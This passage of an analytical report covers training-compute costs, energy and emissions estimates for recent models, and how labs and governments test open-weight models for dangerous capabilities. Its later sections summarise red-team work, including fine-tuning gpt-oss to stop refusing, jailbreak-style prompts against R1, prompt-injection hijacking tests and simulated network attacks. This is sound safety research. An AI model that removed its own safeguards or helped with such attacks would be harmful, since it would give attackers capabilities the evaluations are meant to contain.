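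These shares are only a rough guide to the development cost of a particular model, because they describe how a company divided its budget over a year. Some of that year's research goes into models that will come out later, and a growing company spends more on these than it spent preparing the current ones. Applying the shares to DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough estimate of $25 million to $58 million for development compute. This is more useful than either $5.6 million or $1.6 billion, but DeepSeek hasn't published the figures that would confirm it.

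*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual study of corporate disclosure by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), includes cost breakdowns from two companies. IBM reported spending $10 million on one of its Granite models, including $2 million on the final pretraining run. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, reported spending $7 million to $8 million, mostly on compute.

IBM's 20% resembles Epoch's result for MiniMax, but Epoch's final runs include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while IBM's $2 million covers only pretraining. Writer's breakdown instead shows how much of its total went to compute of any kind. Writer's total is close to IBM's, but the two companies may have spent different amounts on their final runs. IBM's figures are unusually helpful because they come from the developer and apply to a single model. A reader who saw only the $2 million would underestimate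 the model's cost by a factor of five.

### When each figure is useful

The final-run figure is the right one for comparing two training methods. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B were trained on similar amounts of text, and the gap in GPU-hours shows how many DeepSeek saved with a mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic. Counting experiments would blur this comparison, because the GPU-hours spent on them depend on how many ideas each lab tried. The final run is also the part outsiders can check against parameter and token counts.

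The figure for the final run also gives a rough idea of the cost of copying a model. Epoch notes that a competitor who learns which methods work can skip much of the exploration and get similar results for a fraction of the original cost. For this reason, Epoch expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai doesn't. The final run's cost is only a minimum, because a copier still has to get the methods working on its own chips.

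Development compute matters more for judging what it takes to build a competitive lab, or whether export controls leave Chinese companies with enough chips. V3's final run used 2,048 chips for about 57 days, but that doesn't show that a company with only 2,048 chips could have developed V3, since it would also have needed them for the experiments. Investors were using the wrong figure when they took $5.6 million as a sign that AI would soon need far fewer chips.

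Governments can make the same mistake. *Buy versus Build an LLM*, a guide for governments deciding whether to develop their own model, includes a table that lists $5.576 million simply as V3's cost. A ministry that budgeted this amount could pay for one successful run, provided that its engineers already knew exactly what to do.

For some purposes neither figure is quite right. The EU has its own rule about which computation counts toward its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Someone studying how capability depends on compute should count the compute used to train the earlier models that a new one builds on, but leave out experiments that contributed nothing to the weights.

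### Is Kimi K3 really 2.5 times as efficient?

Moonshot AI announced that K3 had "an approximate 2.5× improvement in overall scaling efficiency" over K2. At launch, *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explained this as how much the model improves for a given amount of compute. According to Neurohive, in the technical report the figure means that K3 reaches the same loss as K2 on text kept out of training with about 2.5 times less compute.

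The two readings are far apart. Labs usually make this kind of comparison by training models of several sizes with each method and drawing a curve of loss against compute. In the simplest version,

L(C) = a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b come from fitting the curve. A method that is 2.5 times as efficient has the same loss at C that the old one has at 2.5 × C. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that b was about 0.05 for the models they studied. With that value, 2.5 times the efficiency lowers the loss by only 4.5% at equal compute. That can be a valuable gain, but nobody would call it 2.5 times as much intelligence.

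The size of the claim is plausible. K3 came out a year after K2, and in 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, or falling by a factor of 2.8 a year.

The source of the gain is harder to identify. Moonshot AI credits better data as well as the new architecture, so another lab that copied the architecture from the published weights might get a gain much smaller than 2.5. K3 would also look better on test text that resembled the data its developers added to training. The company readjusted the batch size, learning rate and other settings for K3, so the comparison is fair only if K2's method received similar tuning. Moonshot AI evidently understands this, since it searched for the best settings for each method separately when it compared two ways of lowering the learning rate during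 training.

The figure leaves out reinforcement learning and the experiments that made K3's pretraining more efficient. Those experiments may well have saved more compute than they used. If K3's pretraining took 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, K2's methods would have needed 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the same loss, so the more efficient methods saved 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP on this one run.

The estimate of 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for K3's pretraining compute assumes 32 trillion training tokens. On that assumption, K3 used 6.7 times as much pretraining compute as K2, and its better methods made this equivalent to about 17 times K2's compute. If K3 was instead trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, as K2 was, it used 3.3 times as much, equivalent to about 8 times. Moonshot AI has published the efficiency gain but not the token count, so outsiders can't tell how much of K3's progress came from better methods and how much from more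 compute.

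## What do labs report about energy and emissions?

Most labs report neither energy use nor emissions. In the 2025 transparency index, Wan and colleagues found that ten of thirteen companies disclosed none of the key environmental information, such as energy use, carbon emissions and water use. One of the ten, AI21 Labs, had given figures for compute and energy a year earlier. If a lab publishes its GPU-hours, or enough information to calculate them, outsiders can still estimate electricity use and emissions, but they have to make several more assumptions.

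### From GPU-hours to emissions

The estimate is a chain of multiplications:

electricity = GPU-hours × power per chip × server factor × data-center factor

emissions = electricity × carbon intensity of the grid

Ai2 has published every number in this chain for OLMo 3, which comes in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) recorded the GPUs' power draw more than once a second. Ai2's Nvidia H100 GPUs can each draw up to 700 watts, and they averaged about 630 in the final training runs.

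Many estimates assume that chips always draw their maximum power, which is usually a little too high because a chip draws less while it waits. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Ai2 study, found that power fell from over 600 watts to just over 100 whenever the software saved a copy of the model.

The server factor covers the processors, memory and network equipment around the GPUs. Ai2 uses 1.74, an estimate from Epoch AI. Then comes the data center's own overhead, mainly cooling. Operators express it as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a data center uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. The data center in Texas where Ai2 trained OLMo 3 has a PUE of 1.2. So each GPU-hour took

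0.63 × 1.74 × 1.2 ≈ 1.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh)

which is about twice what the chip itself used. The final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours, or 1.95 gigawatt-hours (GWh). The local power company emits 0.332 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, which brings the total to 647 metric tons.

### An estimate for Mistral Large 4

Mistral's documentation for Large 4 lists the model's size, context length and prices, but no energy figure for training. In its launch post, Mistral puts the number of chips at 3,800, slightly below the 4,000 that Franzen reported. Franzen also reported a training time of roughly two months.

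The power per chip is harder to pin down. Mistral has installed two kinds of Grace Blackwell chip, the GB200 and the newer GB300, and hasn't said which it used for this run. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- In the low case, each chip needs as much electricity as one of Ai2's H100s, with overheads. This is almost certainly too little, since Blackwell chips draw more power.
- In the middle case, the chips are GB200s, which have a maximum of 1,200 watts. They run at 90% of it, as Ai2's chips did, and Ai2's factors for the server and the data center apply.
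- The high case divides the capacity of a whole data center by its number of GPUs. According to CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs*, Mistral's site near Paris will have 44 megawatts for 13,800 GB300 chips, or 3.2 kilowatts each. Few data centers run at full capacity.
- The electricity comes from the French grid, which is mostly nuclear. Estimates of its carbon intensity range from about 20 to 50 grams per kWh, depending on the year and on whether they include emissions from mining fuel and building power plants.

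| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3,800 | 3,800 | 4,000 |
| Days | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| GPU-hours | 4.6 million | 5.5 million | 6.7 million |
| Electricity per GPU-hour, with overheads | 1.3 kWh | 2.25 kWh | 3.2 kWh |
| Total electricity | 6 GWh | 12 GWh | 21 GWh |
| Carbon intensity | 20 g/kWh | 50 g/kWh | 50 g/kWh |
| Emissions | 120 tons | 620 tons | 1,070 tons |

Location affects the estimate more than anything else in the table. The middle case would come to 4,100 tons at the carbon intensity of Ai2's supplier in Texas. France is a reasonable guess because Nvidia places the 44-megawatt site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, but Mistral refers only to its data centers "in Europe" and has also been preparing a site in Sweden. Sweden's grid is about as clean as France's, so the estimate would change little if the location were Sweden.

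The table stops at the October preview, after which Mistral spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning before releasing the weights. Using all 3,800 chips for those three weeks would have added about 4 GWh, a third of the middle estimate. The actual amount is probably smaller because the same infrastructure was also serving the preview to users.

None of this includes experiments. If Mistral's ratio of experiments to final runs matched Ai2's for OLMo 3, developing the model would have taken roughly 64 GWh.

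### How Meta's 1,999 tons became zero

Meta's April 2025 model card for Llama 4 gives two figures for emissions from the same electricity, which was used to train the Scout and Maverick models. One is 1,999 tons of CO₂ equivalent, a unit that also counts other greenhouse gases by how much they warm the climate, and the other is zero.

The 1,999 tons is a "location-based" figure, which Meta calculated by multiplying the electricity used by the average emissions per unit of electricity on the grids that supplied its data centers. The figure of zero is "market-based", which means it depends on the electricity a company has paid for. Meta buys enough renewable energy each year to match its consumption, so it may count all its electricity as clean under this method, even if a gas plant was supplying the data center on a windless night.

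The market-based figure is useful for judging how a company spends its money. A long-term contract that gets a new wind farm built cuts emissions, though a certificate from a hydroelectric dam that has been running for fifty years probably changes nothing. The location-based figure is much better for comparing the training of two models, because a lab could double its electricity use and still report zero market-based emissions.

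*OLMo* (2024), an early paper from Ai2, also reports zero emissions for training a 7-billion-parameter model, because the supercomputer runs on renewable energy. The researchers trained a nearly identical model on a grid that emits 0.61 kg per kWh. Training it used less electricity but emitted 70 tons, according to the 2025 study by Morrison and colleagues.

Even the location-based figure for Llama 4, 1,999 tons, is probably too low. The model card lists 7.38 million GPU-hours at 700 watts, or 5.2 GWh. That works out to 0.39 kg per kWh, a normal value for an American grid, so Meta seems to have counted little besides the GPUs. At Ai2's 1.3 kWh per H100-hour, the total would be 9.7 GWh and about 3,700 tons. The card also omits Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta used as a teacher for Maverick.

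Estimates based on average carbon intensity can understate the emissions from a large training run. Morrison and colleagues point out that when a run suddenly needs more power, grid operators tend to start the plants that can respond fastest, which mostly burn fossil fuels.

### Hardware and water

Making the chips causes emissions too. Nvidia had published no figures for its H100 when Ai2 did its 2025 study, so the researchers used an estimate from a study of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, of 3,700 kg of emissions for a server with eight GPUs. This comes to 0.013 kg per GPU-hour of use if the chips run constantly for four years, or twice that if they sit idle half the time.

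Manufacturing the hardware adds an estimated 0.013 kg of emissions per GPU-hour. In Texas, where the electricity for each GPU-hour emits about 0.44 kg, that is only 3% more. Manufacturing matters more on a clean grid: in the middle estimate for Mistral Large 4, the electricity emits 0.11 kg per GPU-hour, so manufacturing would add 12%. Making a Grace Blackwell system also probably emits more than making the older server behind the 0.013 kg estimate.

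Water use includes both the water that many data centers evaporate to cool their equipment and the water that most power plants lose generating electricity. Ai2's Texas data center cools its chips in a closed loop, so Ai2 counts the water used there as zero, but generating the electricity took 1.29 liters per kWh. The figure for its Iowa site is 3.10 liters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the previous generation of models, shows that the 13-billion-parameter model, trained in Iowa, used about twice as much electricity as the 7-billion-parameter model, trained in Texas, but more than four times as much water (892 cubic meters compared with 202).

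With the same two factors, the middle estimate for Mistral Large 4 would be 16,000 or 38,000 cubic meters of water, not counting any evaporation at the data center. Nobody can give a more precise estimate without figures for Mistral's own power supply and cooling.

### Ai2's accounts of OLMo

Ai2's two studies are the most complete disclosures for any language model because they cover experiments as well as the released models. The 2025 study, which covers models of up to 13 billion parameters, reports total emissions of 493 tons. Final training runs accounted for 312 tons, the 813 development runs for 159, and hardware manufacturing for 22.

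The 2026 study of OLMo 3 arrives at a much larger total:

| Part of the work | GPU-hours | Emissions (tons) | Water (cubic meters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final runs | 1.5 million | 647 | 2,512 |
| Development | 6.8 million | 2,757 | 10,714 |
| Generating training data | 4.9 million, on slower chips | 675 | 2,621 |
| Manufacturing the hardware | – | 172 | 40 |
| Total | | 4,251 | 15,887 |

Electricity use totaled 12.3 GWh, and the final runs accounted for 16% of it. Excluding data generation, which Ai2 ran on a different kind of chip, development took 82% of the GPU-hours. Development's share was lowest for pretraining, at 69%, because the final pretraining runs are so large. It was above 91% for every later stage, because Ai2 tried many recipes that each used little compute compared with pretraining.

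Morrison and colleagues compare the 82% with about 50% in the earlier study, but the 50% is development's emissions relative to those of the final runs. Development made up a third of the two together in 2025, so its share rose more than the 2026 study suggests. But the studies overstate how much total emissions grew, because Ai2 didn't use the server factor of 1.74 in 2025. If it had used the same method both times, OLMo 3's emissions would be about five times those of the earlier models, not eight.

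It is unclear how far Ai2's 82% applies to other labs. As a research institute that publishes its experiments, Ai2 may run more of them than other labs do, and its final models are small. But Epoch AI estimated similar shares for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai from financial data.

The 2026 study also compares the energy used to train reasoning and ordinary versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. After the training both versions shared, the reasoning version took 98,000 kWh, about 17 times the ordinary version's 5,700 kWh. Most of the 98,000 kWh went into generating practice answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The chips used to train the model on these answers sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for the next batch. Even so, the 98,000 kWh was only 6% of the energy used in the shared training.

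Ai2 publishes intermediate figures as well as emissions totals, which lets readers catch mistakes. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* gives 257 megawatt-hours before the data center's overhead, while the 2025 study gives 230. The ratio is 1.12, which matches the Iowa site's PUE (the multiplier for that overhead), so someone probably multiplied or divided by it one time too many. Both papers report emissions of 101 tons, but the correct number is either 101 or 90, depending on which energy figure is right.

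The 2025 Apertus technical report is less detailed. It estimates that pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 90 days on 4,096 Nvidia chips and, assuming each chip draws 560 watts, use 5 GWh. The energy figure covers only the computing modules, not cooling or the rest of the data center.

### Mistral's life-cycle analysis

In 2025, Mistral published a life-cycle analysis of Large 2, a dense model from 2024. Such an analysis tries to include everything from making the hardware to disposing of it. According to Mistral's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*, the company did the work with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed it. The analysis followed a method developed by France's national standards organization.

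According to the main results, which Willison quotes, the model had caused 20,400 tons of CO₂-equivalent emissions and consumed 281,000 cubic meters of water by January 2025. It had also used up scarce minerals equivalent to 660 kg of antimony, the metal used as the standard unit for resource depletion. A 400-token reply from Mistral's chatbot caused 1.14 grams of emissions and used 45 milliliters of water, not counting the user's device.

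Mistral attributed 85.5% of the emissions and 91% of the water to "Model training & inference", inference being the use of the finished model. It didn't split the two, which Willison found "a little frustrating". If the 17,400 tons came mostly from training, then training Large 2 emitted far more than the estimate for Large 4 would suggest. If they came mostly from answering users, the figure is of little use for estimating training emissions.

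The period the total covers is also unclear. Mistral described the total as the footprint of training Large 2 "after 18 months of usage", but the model came out in July 2024, six months before the cutoff. The eighteen months may include earlier models or refer to the age of the company. Large 2 also predates Mistral's own data centers, so it may have run on a dirtier grid than Large 4.

Mistral's wording was easy to misread, and news articles made the figures look more precise than they were. *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions*, from DeepLearning.AI, wrongly attributes all 20,400 tons to training, and The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* wrongly says that training alone caused 85.5% of the emissions.

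For Large 4, Mistral could now do much better, since it trained the model on its own machines and can read the meters.

### Google's figure for a single prompt

In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 milliliters of water, and caused 0.03 grams of emissions. Google counted the energy used by the AI chips, the other parts of the server, idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, and the data center's overhead. The AI chips accounted for only 58% of the total.

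But Google left out training and didn't give the number of prompts, so nobody can calculate Gemini's total energy use. A median also doesn't show how much energy the most demanding requests use. If most prompts are short questions and a few start an agent that works for an hour, those few could use most of the electricity without changing the median.

Mistral reports emissions of 1.14 grams per reply, 38 times Google's figure, and water use of 45 milliliters, 173 times Google's. Different accounting methods could explain much of the gap. Google used market-based emissions and counted only the water its data centers consumed, while Mistral set out to cover the whole life cycle. The Decoder makes a similar point about a figure from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said an average ChatGPT query uses 0.32 milliliters of water but didn't explain how OpenAI calculated it.

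Google and Mistral were among the ten companies in the transparency index with no key environmental disclosures. The figures they have published, for one prompt or for an older model, don't cover the training of a current model.

### Estimates that fill the gap

When labs publish no energy or emissions data, people use guesses instead. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues traced several of these in *Misinformation by Omission* (2025). One is the claim that a ChatGPT query uses about 3 watt-hours, ten times as much energy as a Google search. It began in 2023, when the chairman of Google's parent company told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably *cost* ten times as much as a search. Someone multiplied this by the 0.3 watt-hours per search that Google had reported in 2009, and many articles then repeated the result as if it were a measurement.

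Another claim is that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. The number comes from a 2019 paper by three researchers, including Emma Strubell, who later co-wrote both Ai2 studies. It was an estimate for an unusually compute-intensive automated search for a better model design, not for training a typical model. Google, which had run the search, later calculated that its emissions were 1/88 of the estimate. Google could have prevented the confusion by publishing its figure earlier.

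Know Your Compute, a website with figures for many chatbots, lists a query to the open-weight model Mistral Large 3 at 1.5 watt-hours and 0.95 grams of CO₂, on a grid that emits 50 grams per kWh. The grid figure is plausible for France, but 1.5 watt-hours at 50 grams per kWh makes 0.075 grams, so the site's emissions figure is almost thirteen times too high by its own assumptions. The site also compares the query with a Google search at 0.3 watt-hours, a figure from 2009.

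### Does training matter if use takes more?

A lab could object that a figure for training would draw attention to the smaller part of a model's energy use and emissions, because a model is trained once but may be used billions of times. This may well be true for a popular model, but it is less clear for others, and the answer depends on how people run the model.

The 2025 Ai2 study has the best data on the energy used to serve requests. Since Ai2 didn't offer its models to the public as a service, the researchers simulated users by running each model on one H100 and sending it 2,400 chat prompts, either all at once or at a steady rate. OLMo 2 7B used 0.0075 watt-hours per request when all of them arrived together and 0.15 when one arrived every second, because a chip that serves a single user draws nearly as much power as one that serves many. Emissions from use would overtake those from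 the final training run after 21 billion requests if they arrived together, and after one billion if they arrived one per second. Including emissions from development would raise both numbers considerably.

For Mistral Large 4, the uncertainty is greater. At Google's 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, the middle estimate of 12 GWh for training equals the energy used by about 51 billion prompts. At the 1.14 grams per reply that Mistral reported for Large 2, the estimated 620 tons of training emissions equal those of only 540 million replies. These results differ by a factor of almost a hundred, and neither the Google nor the Mistral figure was meant for this model. Coding agents add to the uncertainty because one task can take millions of tokens.

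The objection probably holds for the handful of widely used models, but probably not for the many open-weight models that few people run after the first weeks. It is also a poor reason to withhold the training figure. Anyone with the right hardware can measure the energy of a query once the weights are out, but only the developer can find out how much electricity went into training. The developer already has most of the data because it pays for the power or the machines.

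### What the developer of an open-weight model can measure

A lab that publishes a model's weights can't add up all the energy used to run it, as it could if it served a closed model from its own data centers. People run open-weight models on rented servers, in company data centers and on their own computers, and none of them has to report their energy use to the lab. Download counts don't help much, because one download may serve millions of people through a hosting company while another may sit unused on a disk.

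The developer could instead publish the energy used per request on stated hardware. The figure would be useful only with the test conditions: the type and number of chips, the numerical precision, the length of the prompts and answers, and above all how many requests the machine handled at once, since that alone changed Ai2's result by a factor of twenty. A hosting company or city government could then multiply the figure by its own traffic, PUE and grid carbon intensity.

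Labs need to report a separate energy figure for each effort level of a reasoning model. Mistral Large 4 has three levels, and comparing them by energy per token would be misleading because the number of tokens varies so much. Between the preview and the final release, Mistral cut the output tokens the model needed on Terminal-Bench by 30% while its score rose by 13 points. Unlike energy per token, energy per completed task would show such an improvement.

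Outsiders can measure some of this energy use. The AI Energy Score project, which Hugging Face and Salesforce launched with other partners in 2025, measures how much energy open models use on standard tasks. But testing a model like Kimi K3 properly takes dozens of accelerators, which Moonshot AI already has running. The company could also publish the total electricity used by its apps and programming interface, which would put a lower bound on K3's worldwide energy use.

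## Which safety evaluations are published with open weights?

A lab that offers a model only through its own service can monitor how people use it, ban users, improve its filters and withdraw the model. The lab gives up these options for good when it publishes the weights, because anyone can copy the files and run them on private machines that the lab can't monitor. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, concludes that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

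Safety training adjusts a model's parameters so that it declines harmful requests, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can adjust those parameters again. Testing the model as released therefore doesn't show the limits of what an altered copy can do.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025, alongside a version it had altered for the test and never published. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered version scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

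### What a useful evaluation report contains

A reader needs to know six things to judge a safety evaluation of an open-weight model:

- **The hazard.** A low rate of offensive answers says nothing about whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, and AISI warns that its cyber results say nothing about other dangers.
- **The model version.** Labs often keep training between the test and the release. The report should also say whether any filters around the model were switched on.
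- **The effort spent on drawing out capability.** A low score can mean a weak model or a half-hearted attempt. The number of tries, the tools, the token budget and any extra training all affect the result.
- **A comparison with models already available.** If attackers can already download something equally capable, one more release adds little.
- **Outside testers.** The report should name them and describe what access they had.
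- **The decision rule.** This is the result that would have made the lab keep the weights to itself. A lab that picks the rule after seeing the scores can justify almost any release.

Most companies publish some evaluations of risks, but Wan and colleagues found in their 2025 transparency index that they say little about their methods and that outsiders often can't reproduce the results. Only some companies let third parties test a model before release. On disclosure of risks, IBM scored 100%, DeepSeek and Meta 20%, and Alibaba 0%. These scores measure what a company discloses, not how dangerous its models are. IBM's models were much smaller than the other three companies' flagships, and therefore less alarming.

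### OpenAI's worst-case study

The most thorough published test of an open-weight model before its release is still the one OpenAI did for gpt-oss-120b. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They trained a nearly final version to stop refusing, then trained it further on each subject with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system.

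The researchers assumed the attacker would be a group with technical expertise, good training software and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They ran the same tests on the altered models, three open-weight models (DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3) and o3, a closed OpenAI model.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the release decision. The first was whether attackers could raise gpt-oss-120b to the level OpenAI calls "High" in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

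OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High". In biology, it beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On these, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. On most of OpenAI's tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released.

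The extra cyber training had almost no effect. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles that require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program, but the gain was within the margin of error. Without hints, neither the altered model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as giving up on a promising approach too early or wasting time on slow commands.

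That explanation has become less reassuring since 2025, because labs have improved general ability at long tasks more than anything else. An attacker who starts from a 2026 model gets that improvement without extra work.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have gone further. They also acknowledge that they altered only their own model and tested the three open-weight competitors as released. That comparison understates what the competitors could do if attackers altered them, which strengthens the finding that gpt-oss added little to existing risks.

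They also point out a problem with judging each release against the models already available. If every new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each lab can truthfully say that its release made little difference, while the danger still rises without limit. OpenAI's rule avoids this because its other question sets an absolute ceiling.

### What DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Mistral reported

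DeepSeek published a safety report on R1 with its *Nature* paper, eight months after releasing the weights. It tested the model in many languages with public and in-house collections of harmful questions, and with prompts written to get around refusals. It rated R1's own safety as moderate, about the same as the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as better when R1 was combined with a separate risk control system. People who download the weights have to set up such a system themselves, and someone who intends harm won't. DeepSeek acknowledges in the paper that further training can weaken a public model's protections, but its safety ratings are for the model as released.

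Moonshot AI evaluated Kimi K3's cyber capabilities in the model's technical report. More is known about what it did for K3.1 Pro. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, so that the release wouldn't push the limits of what freely available models can do. It also trained a version without these cuts. Moonshot AI ran both on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

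| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Publishing the score of the more dangerous version is unusual and helpful, because it gives a rough idea of what the released model might do if someone restored the missing skills. But the test was probably small, since all four percentages match a set of 21 tasks with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved. If so, K3.1 Pro solved two fewer tasks after the cuts, which moved it from one task above DeepSeek's open model to one task below. A difference of that size could easily be chance. The version Moonshot AI released still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor, K3, and chance could not easily explain that jump.

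OpenAI had a similar result when it roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources in gpt-oss's pretraining data. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such cuts, and the two did about equally well on biology tests. These are only two cases, and both labs reduced the relevant material instead of removing all of it, but they suggest that labs should test whether filtering worked before assuming it did.

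Mistral staged the release of Large 4. Franzen reports that Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities between the preview and the release of the weights. Staging helps safety because a lab can still cancel the release if testers find something alarming. MiniMax is taking the same approach with M4.

But Mistral was still training Large 4 during the preview, and the model's Terminal-Bench score rose from 28% to 41%, so anyone who tested only the preview tested a noticeably weaker model. According to Stanciuc, Mistral described its early testers only as governments and enterprises. The feedback that led to changes was about convenience. Testers wanted more control over how long the model thinks, so Mistral added two shorter reasoning modes.

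Mistral presents Large 4's cyber skills as a benefit. It reported a score of 79% on a test of finding, reproducing and repairing memory errors in open-source software, and some customers already use the model to look for weaknesses in their own applications. The company argues that defenders can't rely on closed models whose safety systems may refuse legitimate security work. That is a reasonable argument for giving defenders the model, but it doesn't replace testing what attackers could do with it, because attacks also begin with finding and reproducing a flaw.

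### Government tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested several leading Chinese open-weight models. Some tests cover only what a model can do, while others also cover how it responds to misuse.

| Model | Weights released | Government test published | What the test covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | May 1 (CAISI) | Capability and cost |
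| GLM-5.2 | June 16 | Dated July 8 (CAISI) | Capability, resistance to hijacking, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | July 27 | July 23 (CAISI and AISI) | Cyber capability, refusals during the cyber tests |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Early November | December 8 (AISI) | Simulated network attacks |

CAISI (2026) found V4-Pro about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's figure is more believable because it committed to its set of tests in advance and two of them had unpublished questions. Self-reported safety results call for similar caution, because a lab wants its model to score low on tests of danger and can choose which tests to use.

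CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is broader. Z.ai had reported no results on cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. GLM-5.2 resisted all of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but never refused CAISI's ten practical tasks that involved developing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

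In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was still clearly behind the strongest closed models on capability but more resistant to hijacking than the other open models. These results are more mixed than the title of *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a Next Web article about another evaluation of GLM-5.2.

CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its safeguards removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. AISI made no special effort to improve the performance of the open models in its July analysis and thinks it slightly underestimated their performance. Both institutes therefore did less than OpenAI to find the worst case, even though they had the weights.

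AISI found GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI treats this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available to everyone, without safeguards.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is the only model in the table whose government evaluation was published before its weights. The UK AISI / CAISI (2026) assessment appeared four days before Moonshot AI released the weights.

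One part of the study used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Models earn points for each step from triggering a flaw to taking control of the program. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

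K3 earned its entire 32% on the earlier steps, so the score doesn't mean that it can break into a third of the programs. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models did so on an average of 20. Small differences on this benchmark also mean little, since CAISI's earlier report had given GLM-5.2 only 21.4%.

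The other part was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a much harder target.

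Comparing 32% with 76.2% overstates the difference in what an ordinary attacker can get from the models. The institutes tested the American models without the outer safeguards that the public versions have. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the tasks, so anyone with access to the model could use the capabilities measured in the test.

CAISI's results warrant some caution because it has an incentive to find what the Commerce Secretary wants. When NIST announced CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Still, a bias toward making Chinese models look weak would lead CAISI to understate their hacking skills rather than exaggerate them.

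The private security firm Irregular tested a copy of K3 that it ran itself and, like the two governments, placed the model above GLM-5.2 and below the best closed models. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any challenge in Irregular's suite of multi-stage attacks, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. K3 solved nothing in the hardest suite, which requires finding new flaws in real software.

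### Can outsiders do the testing instead?

A lab that publishes weights without much safety testing can argue that it has given everyone else the means to test the model, which no closed lab does. Outsiders can examine the exact model that people will use, with no risk that the lab quietly changes it or blocks their account.

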